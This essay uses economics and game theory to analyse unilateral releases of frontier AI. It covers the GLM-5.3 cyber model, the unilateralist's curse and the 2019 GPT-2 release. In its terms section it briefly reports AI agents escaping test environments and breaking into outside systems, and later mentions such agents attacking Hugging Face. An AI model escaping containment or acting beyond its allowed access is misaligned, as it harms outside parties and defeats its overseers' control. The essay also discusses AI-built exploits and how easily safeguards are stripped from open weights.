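# Unilateral Actors and the Misuse of Frontier AI: Why Single Developers or States Act Against the Collective Interest

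## What it means to act alone with frontier AI

A developer or government acts unilaterally with frontier AI when it alone decides to release, deploy or use a highly capable AI system, although the effects fall on many people who had no part in the decision. Companies do this when they publish or sell a powerful model, and states do it when they use one for espionage or war. Economics and game theory help explain why such acts can leave everyone worse off, and people working on AI governance look for ways to prevent the harmful ones.

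A decision by the Chinese company Z.ai in August 2026 shows the pattern. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, a language model skilled at finding security flaws in software, but held back the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the model had become better at this than planned and that the company wanted to harden it before releasing the weights. On 28 August Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

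Z.ai stood to gain customers, and many others stood to benefit too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, described GLM-5.3 as a possible gift to companies that want a cheap way to scan their own code for bugs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models solved every time.

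The harm from GLM-5.3 falls on people who had no say in when Z.ai published it. When a browser maker repairs a flaw, the repair often appears in the public source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes Firefox, customarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix alone. A report of 29 October 2026, listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, showed GLM-5.3 doing this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits worked with one click by the victim. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, concluded more generally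 from its own tests that anyone waiting to install a fix now faces a much larger threat.

### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a weapon. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, were not misuse because no person intended those attacks. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

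How much control a developer keeps over a model depends largely on how users get access to it. Under hosted access, the model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can monitor requests, block some of them, ban a user or withdraw the model. Open weights are parameters published for download. AISI stressed that publishing them permanently ends all of those options, because users can remove safeguards, share copies and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. A model's training to refuse harmful requests survives publication in principle, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Company policies have begun to reflect the difference between hosted access and open weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that, under rules the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026, approval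 for hosted access does not by itself permit a download.

Staged release means giving a model to selected users before the public, or releasing it in progressively larger versions. Z.ai, for example, first gave its model to vetted security partners for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for access to the models most capable of exploiting flaws and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

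Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its organisation, before a release or without one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. A developer can therefore keep using a model it withholds from customers, and the escaped test agents illustrate that an unreleased system can still harm people outside the organisation.

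An externality is a harm or benefit that an act brings to people other than the actor. Suppose a release earns its developer 10, saves defenders 20 and harms victims of attacks by 50. The net loss is 20, but a developer that counts only its own gain goes ahead. If the victims' loss were 15, the release would produce a net gain of 15, and the developer's reason for it would be the same. Private gain is a poor guide in both cases because it carries almost no information about the effects on defenders and victims.

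### What the collective interest can mean

The collective interest here means what the affected parties would choose together if each could rely on the others to comply. This definition works well when people agree about the facts. For example, if every developer believed a certain release would do more harm than good, and each would hold back if the others did, joint restraint would serve them all.

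People disagree about how open weights affect security. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic, Papadatos, who calls the claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Evidence on how fast defenders repair flaws could narrow the empirical part of this dispute, but no test can settle how to weigh cheaper security for thousands of small firms against a few hospitals out of action.

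In its stronger sense, "collective interest" means the outcome that is best given a pooled estimate of the risk and an agreed weighting of the people affected. Nobody has such an estimate for most releases, and a developer that claims to act for everyone is usually giving its own estimate. In its weaker sense, the term means a procedure that people could accept before they know which side it will favour in a given case, such as independent tests before publication or a fixed interval for defenders. Delangue and Papadatos might both accept a waiting period while expecting different results from it. A real agreement could use only the weaker sense, though it is less satisfying.

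Acting alone is not wrong in itself. Z.ai acted unilaterally both when it decided to wait and when it decided to publish. Amodei described Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with employee-like access to the company) as voluntary and unilateral, and he hopes competitors will follow such examples. A rule requiring everyone's consent would let the most reluctant party block useful acts as well as dangerous ones. The problem is acts that impose serious risk on others and that those others would have declined if they had good information and some assurance about everyone else.

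### Three reasons for harmful action

An actor may misjudge the danger. Developers find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do, let alone what strangers will do with it. Z.ai wrote in the model card for GLM-5.3, the technical description that accompanies a model, that the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected. According to the company's own figures, reproduced by KIberblick, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Such errors are more serious when several developers judge separately, because the most optimistic one decides for all. This is known as the unilateralist's curse.

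An actor may also see the danger clearly and go ahead because it gains while others bear the harm. Better information does not remove this externality. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", though he thinks good examples can counteract it. Economists would normally suggest making the actor pay for the harm, for example through liability, but this is hard to do when the victim of an attack cannot show which model the attacker used.

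An actor may also prefer restraint but go ahead because it expects a rival to act anyway. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quoted Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, since projects that do not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated similar reasoning with numbers. If a developer thinks that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and about 60 per cent in a rival's, stopping alone looks worse than continuing. The arithmetic is sound, but every developer can believe that it is the safest, and they cannot all be right. Researchers use race models to work out when such expectations prevent restraint that both sides would prefer.

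According to Qian, people in Washington said that a larger lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large it had to be. This kind of distrust has no obvious stopping point, so it can justify the next release no matter how far ahead the actor already is.

These reasons call for different remedies. Shared test results help an actor that has misjudged the risk, but not one that knows the risk and lets others bear it. An actor that fears its rival needs some way to check what the rival is doing. In practice, the motives mix. Z.ai may have thought two weeks of testing was enough, wanted the customers, and expected another company to publish something similar soon. Outsiders can't tell from the release which of these motives drove it.

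### Who can act, and how far apart they are

The number of organisations able to act alone is small but well above two. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and their US peers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants that month. Most of these launches did not advance the frontier, and the companies are far from equal. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US developers have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. Governments can also act, as users and buyers of AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, so can anyone with suitable hardware, which for GLM-5.3 means at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. That rules out most laptops but few organisations.

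How soon one actor can match another is a separate matter, and the available figures measure different things.

| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models against best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
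| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US frontier companies against one another | Rarely more than a few months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US frontier companies against Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI's general figure comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Amodei's figures are his judgement as a chief executive. He gave them, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, to explain why he thought a six-week delay in training was substantial.

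AISI based its cyber figure on 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts per model at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI then ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model that stalls partway may lack either the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-protected real ones.

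These lags measure how long ago a closed model had the capability an open model has now, and they do not predict when open models will reach today's frontier. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July figure could not show whether open models would make similar jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American test of a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, also found a wide gap.

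GLM-5.3 came closer on at least one measure. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported Anthropic's finding that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access. GLM-5.3 is also further behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

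However, measuring the lag from public releases understates it, because this leaves out the months when a developer was already using a model internally. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch AI's average lag of about seven months between Chinese and US models.

### What one developer's restraint can achieve

Holding a model back prevents harm only until attackers can get a comparable capability elsewhere. Suppose a developer delays release by *d* months, and a substitute reaches the same attackers after a gap of *g* months. If the model would cause harm at a steady rate of *h* per month, the delay averts at most *h* × min(*d*, *g*). With a gap of four months, a year's delay averts at most four months of harm. During the other eight months, the developer loses sales without protecting anyone, because the model's marginal risk, the risk its release would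 add beyond what other available means already allow, has fallen to zero. A developer that expects a short gap therefore has less reason to delay at all.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the harm as fixed. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same capability without the same safeguards. A flaw that Mozilla fixes during those months stays fixed for users who install the update. Four months of restraint can therefore reduce harm well beyond the fourth month, if defenders use the time.

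The gap also depends partly on what the leader does. Followers learn from the leader's products, above all through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers, now 6 to 7 months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The estimate rests on IFP's calculation that the US advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of it. If that is roughly right, a US developer that withholds a model for longer also gives its followers less to train on, so *g* grows with *d*. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence behind the calculation is scarce, and the argument applies only weakly between US companies, which do not depend on one another's models in the same way.

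A rival that catches up must still decide what to do with the capability. Monitored, hosted access gives attackers much less than downloadable weights do, so the delay that matters most is the one before someone publishes comparable weights. The leader's restraint works only until the least cautious of the capable developers publishes, since a single publication is enough to undo it.

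## How independent judgement produces too many releases

If one publication can undo everyone else's restraint, the risk depends on the chance that at least one capable developer publishes. That chance can be high even when every developer is careful and wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why.

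One example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported some. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought in a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if many other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, their caution made no difference once Austin's rabbits had started to breed.

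Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and therefore tends to pay too much. An overoptimistic bidder bears the loss, whereas the harm from a mistaken release falls on everyone.

### The model and its numbers

Suppose *N* actors can each carry out the same act, such as publishing a model's weights, without anyone's permission. The act has a true value *v* to the world, which is the same whoever does it. Every actor wants to go ahead only if *v* is above zero, but none can observe *v*, so each estimates it with some error. The errors average zero, so no actor is systematically optimistic, and they are independent, so knowing one actor's error would not help predict another's. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive.

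Now let the act be harmful, so that *v* is negative. An actor correctly holds back unless its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of *s*, each actor holds back with probability Φ(−*v*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The harm stays away only if all *N* actors hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that someone acts is

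1 − Φ(−*v*/*s*)ᴺ

If *v* = −1 and *s* = 1, a lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, since Φ(1) is about 0.841. With five actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.841⁵, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent. With ten actors, it is 82 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues say that error becomes more likely than not at four actors, but the exact figure for four is 49.9 per cent.

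Although each of the ten actors is right 84 per cent of the time, the group is wrong 82 per cent of the time. This happens because the highest estimate decides, and the highest estimate gets further from the truth as the number of estimates grows. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that a large group of moderately good judges should do better than any one of them, but it assumes that the majority or the average decides.

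The size of the effect depends on *v* relative to *s*. If the act has a value of −3 and the spread is still 1, the chance that at least one of ten actors carries it out is only about 1 per cent, because a mistake that large is rare. If the value is −1 but the spread is 2, the chance is about 97.5 per cent. The curse is therefore most damaging when the harm is within the range of honest disagreement, which is wide for a new technology. Adding actors always makes a mistaken act more likely, and an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proved that the chance rises towards certainty as *N* grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong an actor can be.

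An actor that knows this can require more than a positive estimate before releasing. To bring the chance of a harmful release by any of ten actors back down to a lone actor's 16 per cent, each must hold back with probability 0.983, which means going ahead only if its estimate is at least about +1.1. Under this rule, a developer that values its release at +0.8 should withhold the model. The rule blocks fewer good releases than it may seem to, because any of the ten actors can go ahead. If the true value is +1, a lone actor that releases on any positive estimate will go ahead 84 per cent of the time, while at least one of ten actors using the stricter threshold will do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

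The chance of a release depends heavily on whether the developers' errors are independent. If all ten rely on one safety test and make exactly the same error, the chance that at least one publishes is 16 per cent, the same as for a single developer. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, it is about 54 per cent. Real developers presumably fall between identical and fully independent errors, since they run many of the same tests and read the same papers but also have evidence of their own. Shared errors make a release less likely without making any developer's judgement more accurate. In the 16 per cent of cases where the common test gives the wrong answer, all ten developers believe that the release is safe, so none of them has reason to object.

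The curse can also prevent good releases. Suppose a release worth +1 needs the consent of ten parties, each of which blocks it if its estimate is below zero. The most pessimistic party now decides, and the chance that somebody blocks the release is again 82 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they treat such cases as the same problem in reverse.

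### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good when any one of them can go ahead, or block, alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer act or block too often if everyone followed the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this: collective deliberation, meta-rationality and moral deference.

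Collective deliberation means sharing data and reasoning before anyone decides. It works very well in the model, where averaging five independent estimates reduces their spread from 1 to 0.45, so the group judges an act with a value of −1 worthwhile only about 1 per cent of the time. In practice, talking takes time, and the parties may not know of one another. If a discovery is dangerous, telling the others about it may be the act in dispute. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts, as Delangue and Papadatos do about open weights.

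Meta-rationality means that each actor corrects its own estimate without consulting anyone. An actor's choice to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, so the actor should judge what the act is probably worth in that case. The others' refusals are evidence that its own estimate is too high. Sensible bidders bid below their estimates for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for going ahead when true values and errors are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A threshold of about 0.7 would be enough to bring the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead at *v* = −1 back to 16 per cent. The best threshold is stricter because a good act has several chances to go ahead, so each actor can be more cautious.

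Sometimes an actor's evidence is only a yes or no, with no estimate to compare with a threshold. The 2013 working paper describes a case in which each actor receives a yes-or-no signal that is right only 75 per cent of the time. If everyone who receives a yes acts on it, the group acts far too often, so each should act on a yes only with some probability, which falls as the group grows. With ten actors, the best probability is about 22 per cent if good and bad acts are equally common and the good ones help as much as the bad ones harm. This figure gives an idea of how little weight one favourable judgement deserves, even though a company is unlikely to decide on a release by lottery.

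Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't make this kind of correction unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tests several theories against the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers that a seller could accept or refuse. In the version where a successful offer was bad news about the item, the average bid was 3.78, when fully rational buyers would have offered about 3. In a version with the opposite trap, buyers bid 0.74 instead of about 1. When there was nothing to infer from success or failure, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2. The buyers seem to have made mistakes only when they had to infer something from another party's decision. The size of the error may not carry over from bidding money in a laboratory to deciding whether to publish research.

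Moral deference requires less reasoning ability. An actor may keep its own opinion about the act but lets the group, or someone the group has chosen, decide. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would work. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, adding more actors does not make the act more likely. Bostrom and colleagues prefer rules that people might accept, such as following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote among those able to act or, when nobody can organise a vote, imagining how it would come out.

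The rules differ in what they do to good acts as well as bad ones. For five actors with independent errors and a spread of 1, the model gives these chances:

| Rule for five actors | A harmful act (*v* = −1) goes ahead | A good act (*v* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on a positive estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
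| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group pools its estimates and uses the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any member may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A vote gets most of the benefit of pooling everything, and members need only reveal a yes or a no. But it is hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes the people the act would affect and everyone who thought it a bad idea early on and so never built the means to do it. But outsiders may lack the information needed to judge, and giving it to them may be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think there is a case for excluding it, though this would not stop it from acting.

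Deference has worked at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the safety concerns. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. Deferring to national law helps less when a technology crosses borders, because the country with the most favorable view of an act is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too.

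*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a new AI model, so that auditors need not fear a developer cutting them off for unflattering results. Such a board would improve the shared evidence, which is a form of deliberation. Developers would be deferring to the board only if they also let it decide whether to release the model.

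### Whether existing pressures already correct the error

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He pointed out that societies have many institutions that catch individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to find such dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but the losses are limited and a few successes make up for them.

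Armstrong thought the curse matters most where such protections are missing. He named three kinds of case: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Extreme risks leave little data, so people must rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which means *s* is large in the formula. He placed future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, in all three categories. Hosted access allows a counterpart to the later stages of testing in his drug example, but there is none once a developer has published the weights.

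*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, is more hostile to a general principle of conformity. It argues that people who act alone are already held back by conformity, loyalty to their group, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that such a principle would slow progress further. The essay lists people who did great good against the prevailing view, including Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It adds that in fields such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers well, and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor.

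Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have made things better, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. Their hard case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among the officials with access to the documents and followed the result, he would have kept them secret. In the 2013 version, they also discussed Galileo, who on a simple reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church, and they called this implication embarrassing.

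They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a wider electorate, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. The 2013 working paper also suggested that humanity may have been lucky: if many acts of defiance were one large bet on science, the bet could have been unwise and still have paid off. This last reply is weak because it could explain away almost any record.

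A reader of the LessWrong essay gave a better answer, that the model assumes common aims. The Church didn't share Galileo's aims, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Harriet Tubman had no reason to average her view of slavery with a slaveholder's. These cases are good reasons not to obey a majority with bad aims, but they have little bearing on honest errors among people who want the same thing. They also show that the remedy can help a group whose aims are bad. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving, and notes that society is better off if they are bad at deferring to one another. A few large AI companies that settle releases among themselves could likewise serve their own interests in the name of safety.

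The essay's argument about drag is more serious, and the model can represent it. Suppose social pressure already makes each of ten actors proceed only if they estimate the act's value to be at least +1.1. A useful act worth +0.5 still goes ahead about 96 per cent of the time. If the actors then read about the curse and raise their thresholds by the same amount again, to +2.2, it goes ahead only a little over a third of the time. Whether the principle helps therefore depends on how strict people's thresholds already are, which is an empirical question and differs between fields.

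Norms against acting alone are probably not strict enough in AI research. Bostrom and colleagues observe that modern science gives honours and prizes for originality and for being first, whereas in earlier centuries it was dangerous to depart from authority. AI developers also gain customers and prestige when they release a strong system, and these private rewards, which the theoretical model leaves out, push them further towards release. The essay's claim that altruists hardly matter in weapons technology is hard to reconcile with the 1979 decision of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, to publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the design, and all had kept it secret.

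Another reader of the essay suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the authors' slogan. Under this rule, people keep the independent thinking that makes a group's pooled judgement valuable, and only their actions are restricted. The restriction is harder to accept in science, because publishing an idea is often the action being restricted.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, gave several groups in turn the chance to act alone. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs of coherent prose, which was new, though it sometimes described impossible events such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version,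 because people might use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or generate spam.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. The company hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication norms.

Others drew different conclusions from the same facts. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI. It accepted that GPT-2 was similar in design to earlier models and that much of its improvement came from more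 data and computing power, but saw value in learning what such models could do with greater resources. Such differences in judgement are roughly what "error" means in the model of independent judgement, although nobody can say which side's error was larger.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. This gave it time to watch how people used the smaller models before it released a larger one.

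#### Leahy holds back

In early June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it on 1 July. He had used free computing time from Google, about 200 hours of his own work and less than €1,000. He disagreed with OpenAI's policy and thought that wide access might help people come to terms with unreliable text on the internet. But he published his reasons first and asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him.

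Staff at OpenAI talked with Leahy for about an hour, which weakened some of his arguments but did not change his decision to publish. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later persuaded him not to. Leahy came to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. He believed that somebody would one day build something dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even when those concerns turned out to be wrong. On 13 June he announced that he would not publish, though he still stood by most of what he had written.

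This is moral deference almost exactly as Bostrom and colleagues describe it. Leahy listened to the others, remained largely unconvinced about this particular release, and complied anyway for the sake of a norm. Withholding the model had little direct effect because it turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that on LAMBADA, a standard test, his model had a perplexity of 109.47 and GPT-2 had 8.63, where a higher score means worse prediction of text. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small one OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it because he believed that its faults were easy to fix and that others could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

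#### Gokaslan and Cohen publish

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided not to release the large version of a conversational model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the larger versions of a similar system, GROVER. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

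Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a full-sized replication of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, a post written with two colleagues, they argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that they had shown it was not. Neither student had worked on language modelling before. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They thought that withholding GPT-2 protected nobody, since many others could replicate it too. They also believed that large models were the best available tool for detecting text from other large models, so publication would help defenders. They had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions.

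AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, later recorded the episode as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is fair, but the students could have shown this without publishing the weights, and publishing them saved everyone else the $50,000 cost of building the model.

#### OpenAI releases the full model

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. Others had released larger language models by then, and the company said that it was completing its plan partly to give the field a test case. It had also learned that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version released in August. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, the average credibility scores were 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The Brown students' publication came after the August release, so it probably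 added little risk too.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this partly reflected the limits of what it could observe. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the company monitored public forums, where the few people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding. It could not observe skilled criminal groups or states this way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that any had done so.

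### How well GPT-2 fits the model

The outline of the case closely fits the model. Several groups could act, and they judged the same release differently. Most held back, but only one had to act for the release to happen. If the replicators had voted in August, a majority might well have voted to wait, although some may have kept their models private for commercial reasons or for lack of time.

The GPT-2 publication is an example of the unilateralist's curse only if it was a mistake, and there is no good evidence that it was. The fact that somebody published doesn't show this. Suppose that half of all possible releases are worth −1 and half +1. When a lone actor decides, 16 per cent of the releases that go ahead are harmful. When any one of ten actors can release, nearly every good release goes ahead, but so do 82 per cent of the bad ones, so about 45 per cent of the releases that go ahead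 are harmful. This is close to the 50 per cent of possible releases that are harmful, so publication by one member of a large group is little evidence of whether publication was wise. The most optimistic judges of GPT-2 may have been right.

The students' reasoning also departs from the model, in which Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the act is fixed and that actors differ only in how they estimate it. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their release would do little harm because others could soon do the same, so the value of the release depended on what other people would do. This argument can be correct for each actor who uses it and still lead the group to publish earlier than any of them would like. Better estimates would not prevent that outcome, which the theory of races addresses more directly.

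The errors were also not independent. The replicators all worked from OpenAI's published description, several of them talked with OpenAI, and Leahy changed his plans after a conversation. Such contact lowers the effective number of separate judges. The contact was also patchy. OpenAI said it was often unclear whom to approach in other organisations about unreleased work. Solaiman and colleagues reported that before the announcement the company had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would build something similar, and that afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. They recommended permanent channels between AI organisations, because the effect of one decision to publish often depends on the decisions of others. A developer that does not know *N* cannot work out how cautious to be, and it cannot hold a vote that includes people it does not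 know about.

Despite his earlier deference, Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a research group that publishes language models openly and drew on his writing to defend doing so. The group argued that delaying releases does not protect public debate from manipulation, because it is not feasible to keep the technology from determined actors. OpenAI had accepted part of this about GPT-2 by November 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for a model that motivated people could rebuild from its published description.

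## Why developers and states race when all would gain from restraint

The students who published a copy of GPT-2 argued that others would soon do the same. A developer that sees the danger clearly can use this argument too. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 and cause harm of 100, of which it would bear 20 per cent through lawsuits, lost reputation or damage to systems it relies on. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus the share of harm it bears. Without this argument, such a developer would withhold the model, because it would lose 20 to gain 10.

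Now suppose that a rival will release a comparable model anyway with probability 0.8, and that a second release does no further damage. The harm then has an 80 per cent chance of happening even if the developer holds back, so its own release adds only 20 to the expected harm. The developer's share of that is 4, less than its profit of 10, so it releases the model. It would do so at any probability above one half. Society is still worse off, because the release adds 20 of expected harm and only 10 of profit.

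The probability that at least one rival releases the model can reach 0.8 even if no rival is reckless. If ten other developers could each release it, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 80 per cent. The developer can therefore expect each rival to hold back and still conclude that its own restraint is nearly pointless.

The calculation assumes that the rival's release leaves the developer's profit unchanged. In practice the rival would take some of the customers, but this changes the decision only if the expected profit falls below 4. Competition can also strengthen the reason to release, because a developer that holds back while its rival releases may lose customers it already has.

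If every developer reasons this way, the forecast comes true. Two identical developers that each expect the other to release with probability 0.8 will both release. The full harm of 100 then occurs, and each earns 10 but bears 20 of the harm, for a net loss of 10. If both had withheld the model, each would have ended at zero. With a forecast of 0.3, each would have expected its release to add harm of 70, of which it would bear 14, and both would have withheld the model. The danger is the same in both cases and both developers judge it correctly, so the outcome depends only on what each expects the other to do.

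### Two games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each side. In the table, a higher number means a better outcome for that side, and the two sides have the same preferences.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
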